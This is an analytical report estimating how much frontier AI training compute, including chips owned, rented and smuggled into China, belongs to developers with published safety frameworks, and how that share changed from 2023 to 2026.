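Epoch AI's ownership series ends with 2025, and the market has changed a lot since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an estimate that Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. That quarter's shipments equal a tenth of all the AI chip capacity bought worldwide by the end of 2025.

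Crediting all TPUs to Google, their designer, no longer works as well as it did. Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders for TPUs with Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom spoke of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026. At about 1,700 watts per chip, that would power roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, which is more than Anthropic used in total in December 2025. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post from October, that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs and that Oracle will offer them to its cloud customers.

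Selling TPUs to Anthropic or OpenAI would not change the covered share, because Google and both buyers have frameworks. TPUs sold to Oracle would count as uncommitted. The covered share by owner could therefore fall slightly during 2026 even if Google's chips sell extremely well.

### From power to chips

Sales figures show what companies bought, but not where the chips went or whether they are switched on. Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* project tracks individual sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. The images can show when a building is finished and how much cooling equipment is beside it. Nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment roughly indicates how much power the site can use.

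Several companies can share one cluster. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle buys the computing equipment, and OpenAI uses it.

Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had 590 megawatts of power for computing equipment in March 2026. Its main chip is Nvidia's GB200, which is rated at 1,200 watts. Adding the rest of the server and a further 14% for other computing equipment brings this to about 2,080 watts. Each chip counts as 2.53 H100e, so

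590 MW ÷ 2,080 W ≈ 284,000 chips

284,000 × 2.53 ≈ 718,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own estimate for that date is only about 510,000 H100e, or roughly 200,000 chips drawing 420 megawatts, so the simple calculation is 40% too high. The gap would disappear if the 590 megawatts included cooling, or if Oracle had not yet installed all the chips the site could power.

Abilene still provides a useful check on Oracle's total. If Oracle bought 7% to 8% of Nvidia's AI chips, it acquired just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Abilene had about 250,000 H100e by September. Oracle could plausibly have put half of its new chips there for OpenAI, which is its largest cloud customer but not its only one.

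CoreWeave has disclosed enough to test the method on a whole company. During 2024 it added 197,000 chips, almost all from the H100's generation, and 290 megawatts of power, or 1,472 watts per chip. For 2025 it disclosed only its power, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought newer chips in the same proportions as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and estimated that it had 781,000 H100e in operation. Including chips waiting for power, it owned about 852,000. At typical rental prices, the operating fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion over the year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. Abilene's ratio of 864 H100e per megawatt gives a similar operating fleet of 734,000.

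The sites that Epoch AI tracks hold only a minority of the world's AI compute, so data on those sites alone is not enough to calculate a market share.

### The Colossus 1 rental

Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX, and the deal also includes part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on cloud computing in 2025.

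On the December 2025 figures, moving Colossus 1's 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would reduce SpaceXAI's capacity from 615,000 to 335,000 H100e and raise Anthropic's from 1.19 million to 1.47 million. SpaceX would still own the chips. The covered share stays the same by either method, but Anthropic now decides what the chips compute, and any model it trains on them falls under its own framework rather than SpaceX's.

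Counting chips by owner and counting them by user give different results when only one of the two parties has a safety framework. At Abilene, OpenAI has a framework but the owner of the chips it rents does not, so a count by owner treats about 510,000 H100e as uncommitted. SpaceX has a framework but Reflection AI, which rents chips from it, does not, so a count by owner treats those chips as committed.

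Crediting the chips to tenants would change the 69% by an uncertain amount. The share would rise to 78% if every chip that Oracle and CoreWeave own served a committed developer. Chips that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX rent to developers without frameworks would lower the share, but nobody outside those companies seems to know how many there are.

The renter has a better claim to control over training than the chips' owner, because it chooses the data and the model and can stop a run. The owner has the most power before it signs the lease and when the lease ends. In between, it may have very little, as Google's agreement to supply Anthropic with up to one million TPUs suggests. SemiAnalysis found that the deal had no clause allowing Google to take the chips back, and that this limited the training of Google's own models, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五*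 (2026), a Taiwanese news article. An owner that can't reclaim chips it wants for itself will probably also find it hard to reclaim them over objections to what a renter is training, unless the contract separately allows it.

When Microsoft runs OpenAI's finished models for its own cloud customers, however, Microsoft both owns and operates the chips, and OpenAI has no operational control over them.

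### Whether a landlord's framework covers its tenants

The Seoul commitments, which prompted most of the cloud companies' frameworks, cover models that a signatory itself develops or deploys, so they don't cover renting out chips. A cloud company comes closer to deploying a model when it sells access to it, as the large cloud companies do with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and the commitments could be read to cover those sales. But that reading would apply only to finished models. The commitments do not require Amazon or Google to find out what a tenant is training, or to refuse a tenant that has no framework.

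California's law doesn't fill this gap, because its duties fall on the company that trains the model. Cloud companies may well keep some powers over misuse in their rental contracts, but those terms are not safety frameworks, and the largest contracts are mostly private.

The 69% measures chips whose owners have made commitments about their own models. The figure would be relevant to other developers' training only if those owners also required renters to have a framework. Even then, a developer without one could seek chips from the owners without a known framework, which had about 6.25 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly as much as the five leading developers used together. Much of this capacity is scattered, not yet installed or already rented out, including to OpenAI, but a developer would not need all of it. At 30% utilisation, CoreWeave's chips alone could perform the 5 × 10^26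 operations of Grok 4's training in a little over three weeks.

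## How much training compute Chinese developers have

Chinese developers are the largest group missing from Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute developers use, and no leading Chinese developer is known to have published a framework. Nobody seems to have published similar estimates for individual Chinese developers, so this calculation starts with the AI chips that Chinese companies own as a group, then adds smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

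### Chips owned by Chinese companies

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or the equivalent of about one million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million. Chinese companies' share has shrunk over time.

The figure adds up sales by three suppliers. For Nvidia, Epoch AI counts the A100 chips that Chinese customers bought before US export controls began in 2022, and the slower models that Nvidia later designed for China (the A800, H800 and H20). These official sales come to about 400,000 H100e, more than half of it from H20s. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report on chip smuggling, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US government restricted them in April 2025. But an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's peak speed, so together they equal around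 220,000 H100e.

AMD disclosed $390 million in sales of its own chip for China in 2025, or about 32,500 chips at Epoch AI's price of $12,000 each. Nearly all the rest, roughly 600,000 H100e, must be Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold everything it made, all of it to Chinese companies.

By early 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, because official Nvidia exports had paused. This ranking uses rated speeds, which may overstate Huawei's contribution relative to Nvidia's. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests by DeepSeek in which the Ascend 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, although its rated speed is 76% of the H100's. Some of Huawei's chips also came from factories outside China. The paper cites an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC shipped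 over two million Ascend processor dies to shell companies linked to Huawei.

Counting cards instead of computing power gives a different ranking. The market research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards in China in 2025, or 55% of the total, and Huawei shipped 812,000, according to The Decoder. An Ascend 910B equals about 0.38 H100e and a 910C about 0.76, so Huawei's cards would equal 0.3 to 0.6 million H100e, which is reasonably close to Epoch AI's total. But IDC also counts about 840,000 cards from Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and other Chinese makers, which Epoch AI leaves out. If those cards were as fast as the 910B, they would add 0.3 million H100e.

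China's own chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The 1% estimate follows from Epoch AI's projections that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia an advantage of about 99 to one. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

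Imports could increase China's computing power much faster than domestic chip production. The US government has approved exports of Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100, though shipments had not begun by January 2026. CFR, an American think tank, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also quadruple the one million H100e that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025.

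Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt, roughly half as many as OpenAI's fleet. At 30% utilisation, it would need about eight months to perform 5 × 10^26 operations, the estimated amount used to train Grok 4.

### Smuggled chips

The one million H100e excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips totaled 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total compute at the median and the majority at the upper end.

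Epoch AI reaches this figure in two ways. One starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe almost 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, most of them in two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI assumes that around a quarter of diverted chips become known, which would imply a total of over 1.1 million H100e. It then allows for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, which lowers the median estimate to 530,000.

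The other estimate starts with the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by their yearly sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips each), then allows for buyers who bypass vendors. This gives 700,000 H100e. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about activity that the people involved try to hide. A detection rate of 10% rather than 80% would make the diversion estimate eight times as large.

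Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China, including chips China made itself, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's import database. Owned and smuggled chips together made up about 8% of the world total at the end of 2025. The two estimates are close, though they cover different periods.

SemiAnalysis has a higher figure. Its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.5 gigawatts, the total would be about 1.0 million H100e if all the chips were H100s and 1.8 million if they were all GB200s. The figure dates from December 2026, so chips that arrived during the year may explain part of the difference.

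Smuggled chips probably matter more for training than their number suggests. Blablová and Rahman found that developers used Western hardware to train over 90% of the 130 notable Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024. Huawei's software is less mature, and developers say it is prone to crashes. ByteDance and Tencent planned to reserve their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's to run finished models. Excluding the slow H20s, official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 total only about 180,000 H100e. Much of China's best hardware for training large models may therefore be smuggled.

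### Chips rented abroad and the November 2026 rule

Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries, which was mostly legal until November 2026. Oracle, for example, rents computing power to ByteDance. Moonshot rents the computing power for its training and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The one million H100e figure excludes these overseas chips too.

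A new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls exports, has restricted this practice since 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Recommender systems for shops and social media are exempt.

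The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies can still supply their own data centres there without a licence if they meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

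There seems to be no public estimate of the total rented capacity, but the disruption gives some idea of its size. SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule. At $3 an hour for each Blackwell chip, on contracts of three to five years, that would pay for about 96,000 to 160,000 chips, or 240,000 to 400,000 H100e. At the much higher short-term prices of late November, it would pay for less than half as many. Some Chinese rentals will have continued under existing contracts, so the calculations below use a higher figure of 500,000 H100e, which is little more than a guess.

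Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas access entirely, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

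SemiAnalysis suggests that developers may adapt by training inside China and serving users from abroad. That would put more of the training on smuggled and Huawei chips. The Chinese delivery company Meituan reports that it has already trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. techbuzzchina examines this claim in detail in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

Meituan's claim is arithmetically plausible. If its model uses about 5.5% of its parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and was trained on 15 to 30 trillion tokens, the run would have taken 5 to 10 × 10^24 FLOP. Fifty thousand Ascend 910Bs could do that in ten to twenty days at 30% utilisation, or in one to two months at 10%. Keeping that many chips working together is harder than reaching the FLOP total.

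### The size of Chinese training runs

The best-known Chinese run is also one of the easiest to calculate. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier, and a third of the cut-off used above for known large runs. DeepSeek built R1, its first major reasoning model, on V3. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

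Chinese developers account for four of the 25 known training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

| Country | Developers | Compute (10^25 FLOP) | Part of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Inflection AI, Nvidia | 156.3 | 92% |
| China | Z.ai, ByteDance, Huawei | 8.4 | 5% |
| France | Mistral AI | 3.2 | 2% |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1.1 | 1% |

Because of the cut-off, the 5% share is probably too low for that period. Twenty more runs the size of DeepSeek-V3 would raise the share to about 9%. But the compute estimates for some Chinese models may be too high. The estimate for Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, for example, is eleven times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. If it is based on benchmark scores, it could have the same flaw as the estimate for DeepSeek-V2.

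There seem to be no public estimates of training compute for the Chinese models of 2026. Reports usually give only a model's total number of parameters, which is not enough for the formula. The Business Times reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and that GLM-5.5 will have roughly three trillion. The next table gives rough ranges for Z.ai's training compute, assuming, as for Meituan, that models use 5.5% of their parameters per token and are trained on 15 to 30 trillion tokens.

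| Model | Parameters used per token | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4's base model | 41 billion | 4–7 × 10^24 | About 1% |
| GLM-5.5 | 165 billion | 1.5–3 × 10^25 | 3–6% |

These figures leave out reinforcement learning, which could add a lot. Even if it doubled the total, GLM-5.5 would need only about an eighth as much compute as Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025. The same method can provide little information about Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba until they disclose more about their latest models.

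Chinese developers could in principle train much larger models. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the chips Huawei aimed to make in 2025 could perform about 10^28 operations a year at peak speed, twenty times the number used to train Grok 4. In practice, dozens of developers share these chips and use many of them to serve customers. At 30% utilisation, all the chips that Chinese companies own could match Grok 4's training compute in under three weeks, but a single developer with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would need more than six months.

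### The effect on the covered share

Suppose that uncommitted frontier developers used every chip that Chinese companies own, about one million H100e. Adding these to the 6.13 million that the five American developers used gives a covered share under the framework rule of

6.13 ÷ (6.13 + 1.0) ≈ 86%

The signature rule also counts Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI. If capacity was proportional to spending, the two had at most about 120,000 H100e between them, and including it raises the share to 88%. 01.AI's capacity is unknown but probably small.

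The broad rule also counts the other companies that signed the Chinese industry pledge, so it excludes only Moonshot, Meituan, StepFun and various smaller developers. If we assume that the excluded developers used a fifth of Chinese compute, developers with safety commitments held 97% of frontier AI training compute under this rule.

The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of Chinese compute, still using 0.12 million for Z.ai and MiniMax and a fifth for companies without any pledge.

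| Chinese compute included | Millions of H100e | Framework rule | Signature rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of owned chips | 0.5 | 92% | 94% | 98% |
| All owned chips | 1.0 | 86% | 88% | 97% |
| Owned and smuggled chips | 1.66 | 79% | 80% | 96% |
| Owned, smuggled and rented chips | 2.16 | 74% | 75% | 95% |
| High case: 1.6 million smuggled, 1.0 million rented | 3.6 | 63% | 64% | 93% |

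Most of these cases probably overstate how much compute Chinese frontier developers have. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent run huge consumer services, and banks, universities and state bodies own chips too. Google's and Meta's AI labs used only about half of their parent companies' running chips. If Chinese frontier developers likewise used about half of the 2.16 million H100e, the framework rule gives 85%, almost the same as counting all the owned chips and no others. So 86% is a reasonable central estimate, though partly because two errors cancel out.

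Smuggling is the largest known uncertainty under the framework and signature rules. It hardly matters under the broad rule, because most of the likely users of smuggled chips have signed the Chinese pledge. If the November 2026 rule works, it should raise the framework share. Removing all the rented chips would raise that share from 74% to 79%, provided developers did not replace them with smuggled ones.

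### Compute and capability

Developers with a small share of training compute can still build models close to the frontier in capability. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, ten times its estimate for R1. As of April 2026, Epoch AI's index of overall capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, showed no dramatic widening of the gap between Chinese developers and the frontier since then.

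Some recent models have improved with little or no growth in size. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, about three to four times its size. 14% of the compute may be enough to develop models with dangerous abilities, such as GLM-5.3's hacking skills.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete. Its main test is whether a method helps these developers more than it helps the leaders, since a technique that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

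Chinese developers probably can't make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms of their own. The shortage encourages them to take risks on efficient designs, and DeepSeek has produced several influential ones. But finding such designs takes many experiments, which also need compute, and some improvements help more in larger training runs. The leading developers can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

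Copying published or leaked ideas takes fewer resources than discovering them. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less compute, and a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But followers still have to work out what matters and complete their own training runs while the leaders keep advancing. Ideas also flow from followers to leaders, especially when Chinese developers publish their methods and weights. The spending of MiniMax and Z.ai shows that copying has not saved them most of the cost of experiments.

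Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, seems to help followers the most. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Distillation doesn't require much data. Developers can distil R1 with around four billion tokens, far less than the 100 billion MiniMax may have obtained from Claude.

Distillation, here training smaller models on R1's outputs, preserved more of R1's performance in mathematics than in science. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token and scores 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Distilled models with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters score 62.1%, 49.1% and 33.8%, respectively. On a mathematics test, R1 scores 97.3% and the distilled models score 94.3%, 92.8% and 83.9%. Distillation therefore seems to reduce compute needs much more for narrow tasks than for a wide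 range of tasks. Overall, Epoch AI makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold but not tenfold.

Applying that guess lowers the framework share. If each unit of Chinese compute achieved as much as three American units, the one million H100e would count as three million and the share would fall to 67%. At ten to one, it would fall to 38%. The share therefore depends heavily on whether it measures the compute developers hold or, as in these two figures, what they can do with it.

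Distillation has become harder since Epoch AI wrote. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned in November that the spread of distillation could undercut the chip controls. Before or after that warning, OpenAI and Anthropic began making it harder to collect their models' answers. One of The Business Times' sources blames these safeguards for part of the delay to GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* says Chinese developers are losing both methods they had relied on. If the delays persist, they will suggest that distillation was replacing a good deal of compute.

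More compute also gives the leaders an advantage that grows over time. They can test more ideas, train larger models and run more copies of their best models to speed up their research. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

A developer that depends on distillation needs someone else to train the stronger model first. If the five American developers all voluntarily stopped at some level of capability, their Chinese rivals could probably approach it with much less compute, but they would need their own experiments and larger training runs to go beyond it. The unadjusted 86% is therefore a better guide to who can pass the current frontier than to who can reach it.

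## How the share moved from 2023 to 2026

The 86% figure is for December 2025, when all five leading American developers had a safety framework. Two years earlier, only OpenAI and Anthropic had one, and the five together used about one eighteenth as much computing capacity. Epoch AI has estimates for all five at the end of 2024 and 2025, but only for OpenAI at the end of 2023, so the other 2023 figures are rough calculations.

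### The five developers at the end of each year

For Google and Meta, the calculation works backwards from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 1.36 million H100e at the end of that year and Meta 0.83 million. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates that they had added about 1.0 million and 0.55 million during the year. That leaves 0.36 million for Google and 0.28 million for Meta at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's medians for 2024 then give the fraction of chips that were running and the fraction of those that the AI laboratory used:

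Google DeepMind: 0.36 million × 71% × 44% ≈ 110,000 H100e

Meta: 0.28 million × 68% × 45% ≈ 85,000 H100e

Dean also cites older Epoch AI estimates that, at the start of 2024, Google had 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e and Meta had 150,000 to 600,000. The figure for Google is slightly below its range, but the top of that range is now implausible because it exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of what Google owned a year later. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* puts Meta's 2023 purchases at 150,000 H100s. If Meta had owned nothing else, its laboratory would have had only about 45,000 H100e.

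Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and about $2.5 billion in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If its spending grew smoothly, it was spending roughly $0.9 billion a year at the end of 2023. That would rent 35,000 H100s at $3 an hour each, a typical price then. The figure of 10,000 for xAI is a guess, since the company was only months old.

The table gives capacity in thousands of H100e, with ranges in brackets.

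| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 103 | 386 (276–485) | 1,743 |
| Google DeepMind | 110 (65–195) | 420 (214–775) | 1,583 |
| Anthropic | 35 | 209 (145–298) | 1,190 |
| Meta | 85 (45–155) | 248 (124–480) | 996 |
| xAI | 10 (0–20) | 203 (171–237) | 615 |
| Total | 343 | 1,466 | 6,127 |
| Covered share, framework rule | 40% (27–56%) | 69% (58–78%) | 100% |
| Covered share, signature rule | 97% (96–100%) | 100% | 100% |

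The range for 2023 comes from setting the estimates for Google, Meta and xAI all high or all low. It leaves out errors in the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, so the true uncertainty is larger. The range for 2024 assumes that the errors in the five estimates are independent. There is no range for 2025 because every developer in the count had a framework, so their sizes don't affect the share.

Under the signature rule, the share barely changed, because four of the five developers had signed the White House commitments in 2023 and xAI signed the Seoul commitments. Under the framework rule, the share more than doubled in two years.

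### What caused the rise

An exact split separates the effect of new commitments from that of unequal growth. Let w be a developer's part of the five developers' compute, and s its status as before. Its contribution to the change in the share is then

average w × change in s + average s × change in w

where each average is taken over the two dates. For xAI, w fell from 13.8% to 10.0% during 2025 while s went from 0 to 1. Its average weight of 11.9% gives 11.9 percentage points for the change of status. The loss of weight, 3.8 points at an average status of one half, takes away 1.9. The table does the same for all five, in percentage points.

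| Developer | Weight, 2024 | Weight, 2025 | From change of status | From change of weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26.3% | 28.4% | 0 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 28.6% | 25.8% | 0 | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Anthropic | 14.3% | 19.4% | 0 | +5.2 | +5.2 |
| Meta | 16.9% | 16.3% | +16.6 | −0.3 | +16.3 |
| xAI | 13.8% | 10.0% | +11.9 | −1.9 | +10.0 |
| All five | | | +28.5 | +2.2 | +30.8 |

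More than nine tenths of the rise came from Meta and xAI publishing frameworks. Capacity growth contributed about two percentage points, mainly because Anthropic's capacity grew almost sixfold while xAI's only tripled. If neither Meta nor xAI had published a framework, the share would have ended 2025 at 74%.

The pattern was much the same the year before. Google's framework of May 2024 added about 30 percentage points to the share, and changes in the developers' relative sizes reduced it by about one. These estimates are less reliable because they depend on the rough figures for 2023.

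Meta and xAI were part of a wider rush to publish frameworks. METR (2025) had compared three frameworks in August 2024, and its update the following March covered twelve, including xAI's draft. Most of the new ones appeared around the deadline companies had accepted at Seoul. The 31 points therefore came from companies doing what they had already promised, and one could argue that they had simply been counted early under the signature rule. But the rule also counted Mistral, which had still not published a framework by December 2025.

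### Entrants and departures

xAI is the only newcomer since 2023 to have joined the largest users of compute. It trained Grok 2 in 2024 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. The first 100,000 chips of its own Colossus 1 data centre were running by that September, and by December xAI had almost as much capacity as Anthropic, about a year and a half after Musk announced the company. The speed was expensive, with about $6 billion of capital spending on Colossus in 2024 alone.

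If xAI had refused to sign at Seoul, the signature share at the end of 2024 would have been 86% rather than 100%. A new developer with enough money can therefore move the share by more than ten points before most observers have decided whether to count it.

In 2026 SpaceX, xAI's new owner, also began renting out compute. Epoch AI puts the two Colossus sites at around 1.4 million H100e by the middle of the year, of which about 1.1 million remained for SpaceX's own laboratory after it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Google then agreed to rent 110,000 chips, probably another 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, so the laboratory's own compute may still grow despite the rentals.

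Epoch AI has no estimate for Microsoft or Amazon, though it thinks their own model efforts may be "quite compute-rich". If each had used a tenth of the chips it owned at the end of 2025 for its own models, the two together would have had about 0.59 million H100e, nearly as much as xAI. Both had frameworks by then, so including them would raise the framework share only from 86% to 87%. Including them would change the 2024 share more, because neither had a framework that year. Even 100,000 H100e between them would lower it from 69% to 65%, making the rise during 2025 steeper.

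There is no public estimate of compute capacity for Mistral, the leading European developer. Even if it had 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including it would have lowered the framework share among American and European developers only from 100% to 98%, and left the signature share unchanged.

Inflection AI, an early signatory, had stopped training frontier models by the time of the Seoul summit. Leaving it out of the series makes the 2023 signature share slightly too low and the 2023 framework share slightly too high. The omission makes little difference after 2023, because a developer that trains no frontier models has no weight in either share.

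The newer laboratories are still planning their computing fleets, and most of what is known about them concerns chips that have not arrived. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has compiled their deals and forecast their capacity in 2028.

| Laboratory | Known arrangements | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | At least 1 GW of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027 | – |
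| Safe Superintelligence | Nvidia partnership of July 2026 to deploy Vera Rubin systems | – |
| Discovery Loop | Launched in August 2026, initially on Google's cloud | 0.21 GW |
| Reflection AI | Rents capacity from SpaceX | 0.12 GW |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Google cloud deal of June 2026 for a large Vera Rubin cluster | – |
| AMI Labs | Uses the cloud company Nebius, no contract of a stated size | – |

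The gigawatt for Thinking Machines would provide at least as much compute as Anthropic had in December 2025. On Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of Nvidia's GB200 chips provides about 1,210 H100e, so a gigawatt would provide 1.2 million. Dean expected the Rubin generation to do almost a quarter more work per watt than the one before it, which would raise the total to 1.5 million.

But Thinking Machines still has to pay for the site, and FutureSearch lowered its forecast for the company slightly because of the capital required. FutureSearch also gives Reflection AI about a one-in-four chance of being acquired mainly for its staff. If the buyer had a safety framework, the acquisition would turn uncommitted compute into committed compute.

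None of these six is known to have published a framework. Discovery Loop was only four months old in December 2026, and its founders include Jeff Dean and other senior Google researchers, so it may still publish one.

### Growth in 2026

There is no estimate yet of the five developers' capacity at the end of 2026, but there is a good deal of evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI cites forecasts that each would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by then, and expects computing power to grow about fourfold during the year. Fourfold growth from December 2025 would give OpenAI 7.0 million H100e and Anthropic 4.8 million, or 11.7 million together. The power forecasts lead to a similar total of about 12 million, though split almost evenly, if each company reaches 5.5 gigawatts and all the hardware it adds is as efficient as a GB200.

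Spending also suggests that Anthropic is catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's third-quarter spending comes to almost $40 billion at an annual rate, against the $50 billion OpenAI planned for all of 2026. In 2025 Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI. The spending figures overstate how far it has caught up, since it rented Colossus 1 at what may be a large premium. But Colossus 1 and an expansion of Amazon's campus in Indiana added about 480,000 H100e in the first half of the year, which alone would take Anthropic from 1.19 million to 1.67 million.

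For Google DeepMind and Meta there is little to go on. The simplest assumption is that they grew with the industry, whose computing capacity increased 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI. With SpaceX's laboratory held at 1.1 million H100e, the projection for December 2026 is

7.0 + 4.8 + 4.1 + 2.6 + 1.1 ≈ 19.5 million H100e

If all five grew at the same rate as the industry, the total would be 15.9 million. In both cases, the covered share among them would stay at 100% as long as they all keep their frameworks, so further growth can't raise it.

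Their share of the world's AI chips can still grow. The next table compares the five's chips with all those in operation worldwide. It assumes that the worldwide stock tripled in 2025, as total sales did, and grew 2.6-fold in 2026.

| Date | Chips in operation (millions of H100e) | Held by the five | Held by those with a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 5.3 | 27% | 19% |
| End of 2025 | 16 | 38% | 38% |
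| End of 2026, projected | 42 | 38–47% | 38–47% |

The five developers' share rose by about eleven points in 2025 through growth alone, with no new commitments. The framework column rose by nineteen points because Meta and xAI also changed status. Nearly all of the possible increase in 2026 would come from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined share of the world's running chips would rise from 18% to 28%.

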